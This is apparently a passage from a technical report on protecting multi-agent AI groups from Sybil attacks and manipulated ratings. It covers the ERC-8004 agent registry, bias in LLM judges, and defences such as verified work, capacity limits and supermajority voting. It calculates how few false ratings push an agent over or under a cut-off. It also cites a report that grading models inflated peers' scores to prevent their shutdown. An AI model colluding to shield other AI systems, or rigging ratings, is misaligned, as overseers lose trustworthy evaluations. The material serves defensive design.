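With β at 0.1, one failure and 64 easy successes give a score of 0.865, which was enough to win the phone tasks. Xia and Wang found that an attacker with two or more failures did not succeed with up to 64 easy tasks. By the formula, though, an attacker with two failures would reach the same score after 128 easy tasks, so the rule makes the attack take more work but doesn't prevent it. An agent with a little real ability could also carry out the attack with much less work, since completing one simple phone task would satisfy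 the rule and give it a perfect score.

Part of the problem is that the formula has no prior. With the Beta score's flat prior, an attacker with no phone record would need 54 easy successes to reach 0.865, so limits on easy tasks would have some effect.

### When people could pay for a better record

*Cooperation Survives and Cheating Pays in a Dynamic Network Structure* (Antonioni, Sánchez and Tomassini, 2016) reports an experiment in which people chose their own links and some could buy a better reputation. In the experiment, 140 students played in groups of 20. Each student began with links to four others and played 30 rounds without knowing when the game would end.

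In each round, players chose whether to cooperate with all their neighbours or with none of them. Two cooperators earned seven points each. If only one player cooperated, the defector earned ten and the cooperator earned nothing. Two defectors earned nothing. Players could then cut a link or offer one to a stranger. They could see only how often the other person had cooperated in the last five rounds, as a score from 0 to 5.

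Sixty of the students played with true scores. The other 80 could raise their displayed score for one round by giving up four points per step, and everyone knew this was possible. A player with four cooperating neighbours earned 40 points by defecting and 28 by cooperating, so a defector who gave up eight points to display a score of 3 instead of 1 still earned four points more than by cooperating.

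About 60% of the players who could fake their scores rarely did so, buying less than half a step per round on average. The rest cooperated less but usually displayed a score of about 3, so they looked much like everyone else. They kept more links than the honest players and earned more, even after paying for the false scores. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.370 when players could fake their scores and 0.271 when they could not.

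The overall level of cooperation hardly changed, and players cut links about 20% of the time in both versions, so an observer could not have detected the cheating from either figure. A group of AI agents could have the same problem if it tracked only its average success rate and how often it reconfigured. Links would change at a normal rate, but cheats would keep links they should have lost. AI agents may respond differently from students. The result also depends on the price, as very few players paid for a false score in a trial where each step cost nine points.

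### Bias in models that rate other models

Ratings can also favour the wrong agent when nobody is trying to cheat. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent language models answer 620 medical questions from doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing which model had written each one. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other models did. All eight favoured their own answers, by between 0.32 places (Qwen 3.8 27B) and 2.94 places (GPT-5.6 Sol).

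This method compares different judges' rankings of the same answer, so a model doesn't appear biased just because its answers are good. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) criticises earlier studies for confusing bias with answer quality. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99% of the competing ones, but the other judges also ranked them best, and its bias was only 0.97 places. Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers, so the study can't show which judges were closest to the truth.

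Hiding names, an obvious precaution, made little difference in this test. When Ansari and colleagues showed the judges who had written each answer, the bias fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, got a different result when models judged selections instead of written text. The models did not favour their own selections when the source was hidden. But at equal quality, they gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as another's, even when the labels were false. Hiding names can therefore remove the effect of a label, but a judge may still favour a familiar writing style.

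Clear grading criteria don't solve the problem either, as Ansari and colleagues found about the same bias with and without them. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models favour their own work because they find its wording predictable. Among the most predictable answers, the bias almost disappeared on health questions but remained substantial on programming tasks.

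Models may also favour others from the same developer. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) compared four older families of open models, with no model judging its own answers. Judges supported their own family's answers by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more than other judges did, and by 6.7 on average. Changing which families were on the panel altered the outcome of 18.5% of comparisons, relative to a balanced panel. The order of the answers mattered even more, with judges changing their choice 55% of the time when the researchers swapped it.

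A bias of this size could change the decision on whether to replace D. If E ran on the same model family as D and overestimated D's chance of success by 0.067, the expected gain from replacing D over 30 tasks would appear two tasks smaller, which equals the assumed loss from switching. The effect could also build up, because raters that favour their own family would tend to choose newcomers from it, and those newcomers would later become raters. Some models may protect others more actively. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that models grading their peers sometimes inflated low scores to keep those peers from being shut down.

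## Manipulated ratings in a public agent registry

Most of the evidence on false ratings so far comes from proofs, simulations and laboratory experiments. ERC-8004, a public system for registering and rating AI agents, provides records from real use. The coding group's orchestrator could look there to replace D, because the system lists agents the group has never worked with, along with ratings from other people and agents.

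### How ERC-8004 works

ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for Ethereum, a blockchain, which is a public ledger that many computers maintain together. According to Biometric Update's *No trust required with 8004, a new Ethereum protocol for trustless agents*, its authors come from the Ethereum Foundation, MetaMask, Coinbase and Google. The standard describes three registries, each of them a program that runs on the blockchain:

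- The Identity Registry gives each agent a number and links it to a file that describes the agent and how to reach it.
- The Reputation Registry stores ratings.
- The Validation Registry is meant to store the results of independent checks, for example by someone who reruns an agent's work.

The first two went live on Ethereum on January 29, 2026, and on two other blockchains about four days later. Anyone can register an agent for a small transaction fee. No authority checks who is behind each name, so Douceur's result implies that the registry can't keep Sybils out.

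The rules on who may rate an agent became looser before the launch. The first draft of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) required an agent to authorise a client before that client could rate it. A later version on Ethereum's standards site kept this rule and limited scores to between 0 and 100. The registry now in use has neither restriction. Anyone except an agent's owner or authorised operators can rate it, using almost any positive or negative number and choosing a tag for what the number measures. The old rule never stopped an owner from authorising Sybils, but it did let an agent refuse ratings from strangers. Without it, unhappy clients can rate an agent without its permission, but so can people who have never used it.

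The registry can average an agent's ratings, but whoever requests the average must list the raters to include. The standard is meant to be used with outside services that work out which raters deserve trust. One such service, an explorer run by Quicknode (2026), counts only ratings between 0 and 100 that carry an approved tag. This filter removes irrelevant numbers, but an attacker can pass it by submitting a rating of 100 under an approved tag.

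### What the registry contained by May 2026

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the first study of ERC-8004 on several blockchains. It uses every registration and rating on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base up to May 13, 2026, the files these records linked to, and data on transaction fees and payments to agents.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
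| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with at least one rating | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Raters | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings with no evidence of an interaction | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most of these agents were not available for hire. Only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid description file that listed at least one service.

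Xiong and colleagues set four conditions for a score that others can rely on:

- The ratings measure the same thing on the same scale.
- A few dishonest raters can't move the score as they like.
- Each rating reflects a real interaction with the agent.
- Manipulating the score costs more than an attacker could gain from it.

They concluded that the registry met none of these conditions. It failed the first because some raters used the rating field for an agent's revenue in dollars and others for a yes-or-no answer. Selecting a single tag doesn't fix this, because raters on Ethereum used the tag "review" for scores out of 5 as well as scores out of 100. An agent with 5 out of 5 from one client and 100 out of 100 from another would average 52.5 despite two perfect ratings.

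Raters can attach a record of a payment or a task as evidence of a real interaction, but almost none did. Xiong and colleagues therefore checked whether raters on Base had made the type of payment that agents there usually accept. Only 6.2% had done so during the study period, and they wrote 5.1% of the ratings. Nobody can confirm the other ratings from the public record, but they are not necessarily false, since a client may have used a free service or paid in another way.

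Scores on different blockchains were also almost uncorrelated. For 159 agents rated on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, the correlation was 0.05. Nearly all of them scored between 90 and 100 on BNB Smart Chain, which left little variation to compare, but their scores on Base ranged from 40 to 100. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* proposes linking an agent's identities across blockchains. Xiong and colleagues warn that sharing scores this way would spread manipulation from the weakest blockchain to the others, unless each blockchain first made its ratings more reliable.

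### How many false ratings it takes to move an average

If ratings can be any size, one is enough to move an average anywhere. Suppose an agent has n ratings with a mean of m, and an attacker wants the mean to be c. After one more rating, the total must be (n + 1) × c, and it is currently n × m. The attacker therefore submits

false rating = (n + 1) × c − n × m

The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9. A single rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its mean to zero.

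Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 prevents this, but an attacker can still submit several top ratings. If it adds k ratings of 100, the new mean is

(n × m + 100 × k) / (n + k)

For this to reach the cut-off c, k must be at least

n × (c − m) / (100 − c)

rounded up to a whole number. The top line is the total shortfall of the existing ratings, and the bottom line is how far each new rating exceeds the cut-off. Four ratings averaging 80 fall short of a cut-off of 90 by 40 points in total. Each top rating exceeds it by 10, so the attacker needs four.

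The attack was even easier against most agents in the registry because they had so few ratings. Xiong and colleagues looked only at tags that raters appeared to use for scores out of 100, and found that one top rating was enough to raise the median agent on each blockchain to 90. Between 68% and 88% of agents needed five or fewer. An agent with no ratings also needs only one, so D's owner could register D again and give it a perfect score in two transactions.

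It takes even less to pull a good agent below the cut-off, because a rating of zero is 90 points below it, while a top rating is only 10 points above. An agent with ten ratings of 95 would fall to a mean of 86.4 after a single zero. If the orchestrator removed agents whose mean fell below 90, one stranger could get a good agent removed for less than a cent on Base.

### Why a median resists better, and when it doesn't

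The median is the middle rating when all the ratings are sorted, or the average of the middle two when their number is even. A single extreme rating barely moves it, because the median depends on the order of the ratings and not how far apart they are. Attackers need to supply about half of all the ratings to move the median as far as they like. The number of false ratings they need depends on the existing ratings and on whether they want to raise or lower the median.

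| Existing ratings | Attacker's aim | False ratings needed, mean | False ratings needed, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten of 95 | Below 90 | 1 | 10 |
| Twenty of 88 | At least 90 | 4 | 20 |
| Four of 80 | At least 90 | 4 | 4 |
| Four of 60 | At least 90 | 12 | 5 |

The median protects good agents from false low ratings and makes it harder to push an agent that is just below the cut-off over it. It offers no advantage in the example with four ratings of 80. It does worse than the mean when someone inflates a bad agent's ratings, because five top ratings outnumber four poor ones, however poor those are. An orchestrator might therefore use the median to decide whether to remove an agent, but should be more careful about using it to admit one.

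The median also does little for agents with very short records. By the start of December 2026, the commercial data service ASPERN had counted 236,802 rated agents, of which 92% had exactly one rater. If that rater left only one rating, a single added false rating would make up half the record, and the median of two ratings is the same as their mean. Even for the most-rated agent, which has 1,552 ratings, adding as many false ones would cost only about $4 at the median price on Base.

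### Were the suspicious raters really Sybils?

Xiong and colleagues looked for Sybils by tracing each rater's first funding to its source, since someone has to send a new blockchain account a little of the blockchain's currency before it can pay fees. They flagged raters that shared a source, including raters on different blockchains.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
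| Ratings from flagged raters | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings after removing these | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Accounts funded from the same source may belong to unrelated people. For example, two strangers who buy their first tokens from the same exchange may receive them from the same account. Xiong and colleagues excluded sources that were programs on the blockchain, but exchanges often pay withdrawals from ordinary accounts. The researchers do not describe removing those accounts, and they do not estimate how often the method flags unrelated raters. Tracing the money back through several accounts makes the problem worse, because everyone whose funds came from one exchange could end up in the same group.

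The appendices contain stronger evidence. On Base, one operator funded 80 accounts, and each gave ten agents a score of 100. All but one then stopped making transactions. Eighty independent clients probably wouldn't behave this way. But the operator had paid the accounts through a program, which the main detection rule would have excluded as a funding source. The case shows that mass-produced ratings exist and that the rule can miss them, but it doesn't show how many of the flagged raters are Sybils.

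On BNB Smart Chain, 20 accounts with a common source wrote 21,863 ratings, about three-quarters of the total there. Nearly three-quarters of those ratings were scores of 70, an odd choice for someone trying to promote an agent. The ratings could have come from an automated rating service that used several accounts, rather than from an owner praising its own agent. Even then, it would be a mistake to count the 20 accounts as 20 independent raters.

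The effect on scores also varied. Xiong and colleagues removed the flagged ratings and recalculated the scores of agents that still had other ratings. On Ethereum, scores fell by a median of 11 points, which suggests that the flagged ratings had inflated them. On BNB Smart Chain, scores rose by a median of 9.1 points, and on Base they hardly changed. The clearest sign of self-promotion was among Ethereum agents that offered a service. Flagged raters had rated 81% of them, and removing those ratings lowered scores by a median of 15.9 points.

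The few ratings with payment records raise further doubts about the method. On Base, 770 ratings had such a record, and the method flagged 713 of them. Xiong and colleagues matched 668 of the 770 to real payments into a shared account that holds clients' money until a job is done, so at least 611 of the flagged ratings referred to real payments. Some raters may have copied the details of other people's payments, which are public, or colluding agents may have hired one another. But some raters may have been honest clients whose accounts were funded by the same company. The study doesn't report whether the rater and the payer were the same, which would help to tell these explanations apart.

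### Did false ratings change anyone's decision?

Nobody has shown that a group of agents admitted, kept or removed the wrong member because of these ratings. Xiong and colleagues left the effects of manipulation to future work. They did find that the median agent with traceable payments on Base had received $0.70, or 259 times the cost of a false rating. However, that figure is the agent's total earnings, not the extra income an attacker would gain from a better score, which would be zero if clients ignored the scores.

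Measuring the effect would require knowing who hired which agent and when. Many payments go through the shared account on Base, so the records don't show which agent eventually receives the money. They also don't show whether a client looked at an agent's score before hiring it, or used a filtered score from an outside service.

OB-David's *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* examined about 34,000 agents registered on Ethereum up to June 9, 2026, and found that agents rarely rated one another. About 95% had no clients on record, which fits Xiong and colleagues' data, in which only 4.8% of agents on Ethereum had any ratings. More active agents tended to have better reputations, but OB-David thought this was probably because they had more chances to be rated.

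Most ratings came from ordinary accounts, which OB-David took as a sign that people were still doing most of the rating. This is uncertain, because software can also control an ordinary account. Readers of the study pointed out that agents may work together and judge one another without recording it on a blockchain. OB-David agreed that Ethereum's fees probably keep some activity from being recorded, and noted that Base had far more ratings. But if most of Base's ratings come from coordinated accounts, their number is weak evidence of how much agents trust one another.

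### Changes since the study

Xiong and colleagues reported their findings to the standard's proposers and recommended changes. Zhang, Luo and Kate still described ERC-8004 as a proposed standard in *AgentValve* (October 2026), although they counted more than 550,000 registered agent identities.

The Validation Registry could provide better evidence than ratings, but Xiong and colleagues found no working version on the three blockchains. Alchemy, a company that sells blockchain tools, says the registry's developers withdrew it for rework. 林 (2026) reports in *Pocket Network Foundation 聯手推 ERC-8294，強化以太坊去中心化 AI 代理驗證* that the Pocket Network Foundation and its partners submitted a draft extension, ERC-8294, in June 2026. The extension would let a client ask several validators to check an agent's work and specify how many independent operators they must come from, though someone would still have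 to establish which operators are independent.

Two more drafts followed in October. According to EconoTimes' *Ethereum Repository Adds Two Draft Proposals for AI Agent Standards* (2026), ERC-8436 covers how agents make group decisions, and ERC-8444 covers how others discover agents' skills, tasks and identities. A shared voting procedure could help a group decide whether to replace a member, but the vote would still depend on the quality of the ratings it was based on.

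## Protecting the decision from manipulation

A group that relies on ratings can make manipulation harder by limiting what counts as evidence, how much trust strangers can receive, who can join, and how easily members can accuse one another, and by requiring more votes to change the structure. All of these measures also burden honest agents, and none stops every attack.

### Counting only checked work

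In the earlier example, D kept its role because the orchestrator accepted F's false report of three successes without checking it. If the orchestrator had accepted only reports that came with a patch, it could have rerun the tests itself.

*AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a reputation system for coding agents in which each entry in an agent's record gives the task, the kind of check, the result and the strength of the check. A scan that examines code without running it is a weak check, automated tests are stronger, and a review by an expert who tries to break the code is stronger still. Each type of work has its own record, so an agent can't qualify for a database role by correcting documentation.

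In an example from AgentReputation, someone needs a security audit of a program that controls $10 million. One agent has attempted 500 debugging tasks and succeeded on 92%, but it has done only ten security tasks, which automated scanners checked. A newer agent has attempted 50 debugging tasks and 30 security audits, and expert reviewers approved 85% of the audits. An overall score would favour the first agent, but AgentReputation would choose the second.

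Chishti and colleagues present AgentReputation as a conceptual framework and report no large test of it. They leave open how to measure the strength of a check. They also warn that agents may collude with the verifiers who check their work, and suggest assigning verifiers at random. Suppose that 20% of verifiers are dishonest and that a patch needs approval from all three of its verifiers. An owner who can choose the verifiers can always get a bad patch through, but three random ones will all be dishonest only 0.8% of the time. Requiring all three approvals also blocks some good patches. If each verifier wrongly rejects 5% of good patches, a good patch has a 14% chance of being blocked even when all three verifiers are honest. Requiring only two approvals would lower that chance to 0.7%, but random verifiers would then let bad patches through 10% of the time.

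A payment record is weaker evidence than a checked task, because colluding agents can pay each other and then return the money. One response is to give less credit for repeated dealings between the same two agents. *ReputationChain* (Iftekhar, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a scoring system for companies in a supply chain, does this. A company's success counts for less the more often it has dealt with the same partner and the fewer partners it has, but always keeps at least 40% of its usual effect. Failures count in full, so that colluders can't use the discount to soften their own bad results.

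In simulations with 100 companies, ten of them colluding, this discount lowered the colluders' average score from 0.87 to 0.64, but 73% of the colluders still finished above the trust threshold of 0.65. The discount can also penalise honest agents in a small team. Under the published formulas, an agent that works for only one orchestrator and succeeds on 90% of its tasks would average about 0.60, below the threshold. The coding group should therefore discount repeated reports from other agents, but not results the orchestrator has checked itself.

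Evidence requirements also leave honest agents without credit for work that nobody can check, such as patches to private code. And they don't stop an agent from earning credit for a patch that passes every test but contains a security hole.

### Limiting the trust that attackers can reach

An attacker can easily create Sybils, but at least one of them has to win the trust of an honest agent. A link through which an honest agent trusts an attacker's identity is called an attack edge. Haifeng Yu and colleagues designed two defences for social networks, SybilGuard (2006) and SybilLimit (2008), that rely on these edges being few. An honest participant follows random chains of links through the network and accepts a stranger whose chains meet its own. If there are few attack edges, chains that start among Sybils seldom reach honest participants. The number of Sybils accepted then depends on the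 number of attack edges, however many Sybils the attacker creates.

*Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) explains that such defences assume honest participants are well connected to one another and attack edges are rare. Real networks often break these assumptions. *The Sybil Attacks and Defenses* (2013) describes research showing that these methods essentially rank participants by how well connected they are to a trusted participant. An honest team with few outside links can therefore look like a group of Sybils.

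Attack edges can also be common. *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (2011) examined Sybils on Renren, a Chinese social network, and found that most had no links to other Sybils. The rest formed 7,094 separate clusters. The detection methods of the time required a cluster to have more links among its Sybils than to ordinary users, and none of these clusters did. In *Sybil Detection Using Latent Network Structure*, Schoenebeck, Snook and Yu describe a simple kind of attack, already seen in online systems, that methods fail to detect if they assume attack edges are scarce.

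AgentValve, the payment protocol that Zhang and colleagues published in October 2026, limits losses without trying to identify Sybils. Each link has a capacity, the amount of money one agent will risk on another. A client can pay a provider only if the chains of links between them have enough spare capacity, and the payment reserves that capacity until the client reports on the work. A good report frees the capacity and adds the value of the payment to the client's direct link with the provider. A bad report permanently removes the reserved capacity. If the client doesn't report by a deadline, the capacity is freed.

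Every chain from an honest client to an attacker has to cross an attack edge, so honest agents can never have more money at risk at one time than the total capacity of those edges. In AgentValve, once a payment to D or one of its Sybils has reserved A's two units of trust, A can't pay the others. Under maximum flow, they could all draw on the same two units.

Zhang and colleagues built a network of 1,055 agents from Ethereum transactions, treated parts of it as hostile and attached up to 10,000 Sybils. Under AgentValve, the amount at risk stayed the same regardless of the number of Sybils. Under two simpler rules, which trusted providers according to the number or value of their favourable reports, it was 10,000 times as high with 10,000 Sybils as with one. AgentValve's result follows from how it counts capacity, so the test mainly confirms that the software works as designed.

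The protection also blocks honest payments. In a sample of 100 payment requests, each for about $12 or less, the network didn't have enough capacity for 44. AgentValve rejected six more even when it could combine eight chains of up to ten links each. With the same limits, it accepted every request in an artificial network of 8,192 agents with more links per agent, so rejections may become less common as real networks grow. New providers must also buy their first capacity with a non-refundable fee of the same amount.

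Several attacks remain possible:

- **Repeated fraud.** The limit applies at any one moment, so losses can add up. If a client doesn't notice a fault before the deadline, the attacker can use the same capacity again.
- **Building trust and then cheating.** Good work increases an attacker's capacity, which it can later use for fraud.
- **False complaints.** An attacker can pay honest agents for real work to gain links to them, then use those links for payments that it falsely reports as failures. This removes capacity between honest agents. With chains of up to eight links, each dollar the attacker has paid to honest agents can destroy at most $7 of capacity, and simulated attackers averaged $3.60.
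- **Blocking.** An attacker can reserve capacity, wait for the deadline and reserve it again, which keeps honest clients from using it.

AgentValve controls payments, but the orchestrator could limit roles in the same way. If the agents B recommends could hold only two roles in total, B could recommend 50 Sybils and still fill only two roles.

### Keeping the share of attackers low as the group grows

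A group that votes on changes also has to limit the proportion of attackers among its members. In *Sybil-Resilient Conductance-Based Community Expansion*, Poupko, Shahaf and colleagues (2019) worked out when a group can admit new members without letting that proportion rise. They count both Sybils and the real members who vouch for them as attackers.

Their rule uses conductance, a measure of how well connected a group is. For any way of dividing the group in two, count the links between the two parts. Then add up the number of links that each member has, separately for each part, and divide the first count by the smaller of the two totals. The conductance is the lowest result from any division, so it is low if some part of the group has few links to the rest. The group admits a newcomer only if its conductance afterwards is above

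(γ / α) × (1 − β) / β

Here β is the largest share of attackers the group will tolerate, and γ is the largest share of honest members' links that lead to attackers. Each member must have at least a fraction α of the maximum number of links.

Suppose a group has 1,000 members with 100 links each, so α is 1. It tolerates 20% attackers, and at most 10% of honest members' links lead to attackers. The formula gives a minimum conductance of 0.4. With 200 attackers, the 800 honest members have 80,000 links, of which at most 8,000 lead to attackers. The attackers have 20,000 links in total, and 8,000 divided by 20,000 is 0.4. A larger share of attackers would lower this ratio below 0.4, so the group would have refused to grow that way.

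The rule assumes that honest members seldom trust attackers. This may not be true of language-model agents, because an attacker can try to persuade them thousands of times. The group also has to estimate γ. Poupko and colleagues suggest investigating randomly chosen members and those they are linked to, but this can't expose a member who hasn't yet vouched for a Sybil.

Honest newcomers need many links to existing members before they can join, and a group of specialists who mostly know one another may not qualify. Poupko and colleagues acknowledge that requiring more links can stop a group from growing, and that requiring higher conductance can push members to trust people they don't know. *Analysis of the Sybil defense of Duniter-based cryptocurrencies* (2025) found a similar trade-off in currencies whose members certify one another. Their rule on how far newcomers can be from well-connected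 members limits the size of a Sybil attack if there are enough well-connected members, but it also slows the network's growth.

### Making false accusations expensive

Attackers who do get in can accuse honest agents, and in most voting systems a false accusation costs nothing. A deposit would change this. In *Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration*, a proposed regulatory system can confiscate an agent's deposit and withdraw its permissions after arbitration. A group could also require a deposit from anyone who makes an accusation, and keep it if an investigation rejects the claim. If a successful false accusation is worth g to the attacker, and investigators expose false accusations with probability q, the deposit deters the attacker when

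deposit > g × (1 − q) / q

Suppose removing a rival is worth ten tasks' pay. If investigators expose half of all false accusations, the deposit must be more than ten tasks' pay. If they expose 90%, just over one task's pay is enough.

Investigators will also reject some true accusations. If they reject a fifth of them and the deposit is ten tasks' pay, an honest accuser loses two tasks' pay on average and may prefer to stay silent. Rewarding successful accusers would offset this loss but also make false accusations more profitable. As with entry fees, a deposit large enough to deter a wealthy owner may be more than a poor one can afford.

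In *Suicide for the Common Good*, Clulow and Moore proposed a more drastic penalty for accusing another device in a network with no central authority. A device that sees another misbehaving broadcasts a signed accusation, and the network removes both. One honest witness can therefore remove an attacker immediately. Under a voting rule, an attacker can avoid removal by misbehaving in front of fewer devices than the number of votes needed to remove it.

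In the earlier group of ten with three attackers, each false accusation would remove one attacker from the group. The three could remove at most three honest agents, leaving four honest agents and no attackers. Under simple majority voting, the same three attackers could eventually take over the group.

The scheme works only if identities are scarce, because an attacker who can easily create fake identities (Sybils) can sacrifice one to remove each honest agent. The accuser and the accused must also be of similar value, or an attacker could sacrifice a minor agent to remove the orchestrator. Honest members have to value the group above their own place in it, which is plausible for sensors with a single owner but much less so for agents whose owners earn a fee for each task. If a failed test can prove the fault to everyone, the accuser doesn't need to give up its place.

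The system can also run out of honest devices that are still able to make accusations. *A study on certificate revocation in mobile ad hoc networks* (Liu, Nishiyama and colleagues, 2011) addresses this in a related scheme by using a threshold rule to restore devices' ability to accuse. *Zigzag* (Chen, Patankar and colleagues) proposes a milder version in which the accuser and the accused lose only part of their standing.

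*New Strategies for Revocation in Ad-Hoc Networks* (Moore, Clulow and colleagues, 2007) describes regular re-election as an alternative. Each device must periodically collect approvals from enough of its neighbours to stay in the network, so a bad device drops out without anyone accusing it. In a simpler version, devices broadcast lists of the neighbours they trust, and each recipient decides how many endorsements are enough. However, honest devices must also keep collecting approvals, and attackers can force out an honest device that has few other neighbours by withholding their approval. Moore and colleagues also assume that something else keeps Sybils under control, since they could approve one another.

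Quick local removal is most useful where members meet too briefly to build records, as Raya, Manshaei and colleagues argue in *Revocation Games in Ephemeral Networks*. The coding group has long records and tests, so it has less reason to rely on one agent's accusation.

### Requiring more than a simple majority

If the group votes on a change, it can set the threshold high enough that Sybils can't force the change through. Suppose that a share s of the voters are Sybils and all of them vote for the change. To guarantee that more than half of the honest voters also support it, the share of votes in favour must be greater than

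s + (1 − s) / 2 = (1 + s) / 2

If s is 0.2, the change needs more than 60% of all votes. In a group of ten with two Sybils, that means seven votes, so at least five of the eight honest voters must agree.

*Sybil-Resilient Reality-Aware Social Choice* (Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon, 2019) proposes keeping the existing arrangement unless the votes for a change reach a set threshold, and proves that no lower threshold is safe.

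Sybils can also vote against a change that honest agents want. Honest voters can then pass it on their own only if 1 − s > (1 + s) / 2, that is, if s is below one third.

| Sybils' share of voters | Votes needed: more than | Honest voters who must agree if all Sybils oppose: more than |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 55% | 61% |
| 20% | 60% | 75% |
| 30% | 65% | 93% |
| One third | 67% | 100%, which is impossible |

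In a group of ten agents with three attackers, removing an agent takes seven votes, so the attackers need votes from four honest agents, compared with three under a simple majority. If they remove an honest agent, they make up a third of the remaining nine, and the honest agents can no longer pass any change that the attackers oppose.

The group needs an estimate of s to set the threshold. Shahaf and colleagues suggest checking a random sample of voters. If a check of 50 voters in a large group finds five Sybils, the best estimate is 10%. But if the true share were 20%, about one sample in 20 would still contain five or fewer, so a cautious group would require 60% of the votes instead of 55%. The estimate depends on investigators recognising a Sybil when they check one, which is difficult if one owner runs different models under different names.

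The formula also assumes that everyone votes. Suppose that two Sybils and only four of the eight honest agents vote. The Sybils cast a third of the votes, and four votes are enough to exceed 60%, so they can win with the support of only two of the four honest voters. *Safe Voting* (2020) deals with low turnout by adding imaginary votes for the existing arrangement. The group could instead require seven votes however many agents take part, but then no change could pass when only six vote.

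Shahaf and colleagues also cover votes on a number, such as the threshold score below which an agent loses its role. Suppose the threshold is 0.60, eight honest agents vote for values between 0.55 and 0.70, and two Sybils vote for 0.95. Because the median vote is above the current threshold, the rule discards the highest 20% of votes and recalculates the median. It raises the threshold only if the new median is still above 0.60. This reduces honest agents' influence somewhat, because the rule also discards sincere high votes when the Sybils vote for something else.

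Favouring the existing arrangement does harm when that arrangement is the problem. If D is leaking passwords, every failed vote gives it more time, and Sybils with a third of the votes can keep it in place indefinitely. The orchestrator should be able to suspend D's access immediately, without a vote. The suspension should expire unless enough agents vote to make it permanent, because attackers could otherwise use suspensions to remove honest agents. With re-election, an agent instead leaves unless others vote to keep it. This suits a role in which a bad agent could do great damage, provided the group can replace a good agent it loses by mistake.

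### Testing the rules against an informed attacker

Researchers usually test one of these defences at a time, against a few attacks they chose in advance. For example, Zhang and colleagues varied the number of Sybils, and Iftekhar and colleagues didn't test false blame, agents returning under new names, or agents alternating between good and bad behaviour. A better test would cover the whole reconfiguration decision and let the attacker choose its methods after seeing the rules.

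The test could use a coding group like the one in the example, working on bugs with known correct fixes. In some runs, all the agents would be sound. In others, one agent's success rate would fall from 90% to 50% at a random point. Each kind of run should be done with and without an attacker. Attacks on a sound group would show how easily false blame gets good agents removed, while attacks on a group with a failing agent would show how long false praise can protect that agent.

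The attacker should have a stated budget, such as ten identities, 200 honestly completed tasks, and a fixed amount of money for fees and deposits. It should know every threshold, forgetting factor and voting rule, and be able to practise on copies of the group. The only thing it shouldn't know in advance is the outcome of random choices, such as which verifier will check a patch.

| Measure | How to calculate it |
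|---|---|
| False removals | Sound agents removed or demoted per 1,000 tasks |
| Detection delay | Tasks between an agent's decline and the group's response, with a separate count of runs in which the group never responds |
| Performance after the change | Share of the next 100 tasks that the group completes correctly |
| Cost | Computing time, checks and handovers, plus any fees and deposits that honest agents lose |

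The main comparison should be with a group that never reconfigures. That group makes no false removals and has no handovers, but it keeps a failing agent indefinitely. A second comparison group could replace agents at random, as often as the group under test does. If the random group performed as well as the group under test, the scores would not be helping to choose which agents to replace.

All the groups should face the same tasks and the same chance events. Iftekhar and colleagues ran every method on the same simulated events and repeated the comparison 30 times. The colluders' gain typically varied by about 0.02 between runs, but they could still measure the repeated-pair discount's effect as 0.037, give or take 0.001. In the coding test, the researchers could record in advance whether each agent and each possible replacement solves each bug, and use those results for every group.

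Detecting rare errors takes many runs. Even if 300 runs produce no false removals, the true rate could still be about 1% per run. The researchers should also repeat the test with larger attacker budgets until the attacker can make the group do worse than if it had never reconfigured. If an attacker could earn more than that budget by manipulating the group, a person should approve each change before the orchestrator makes it.
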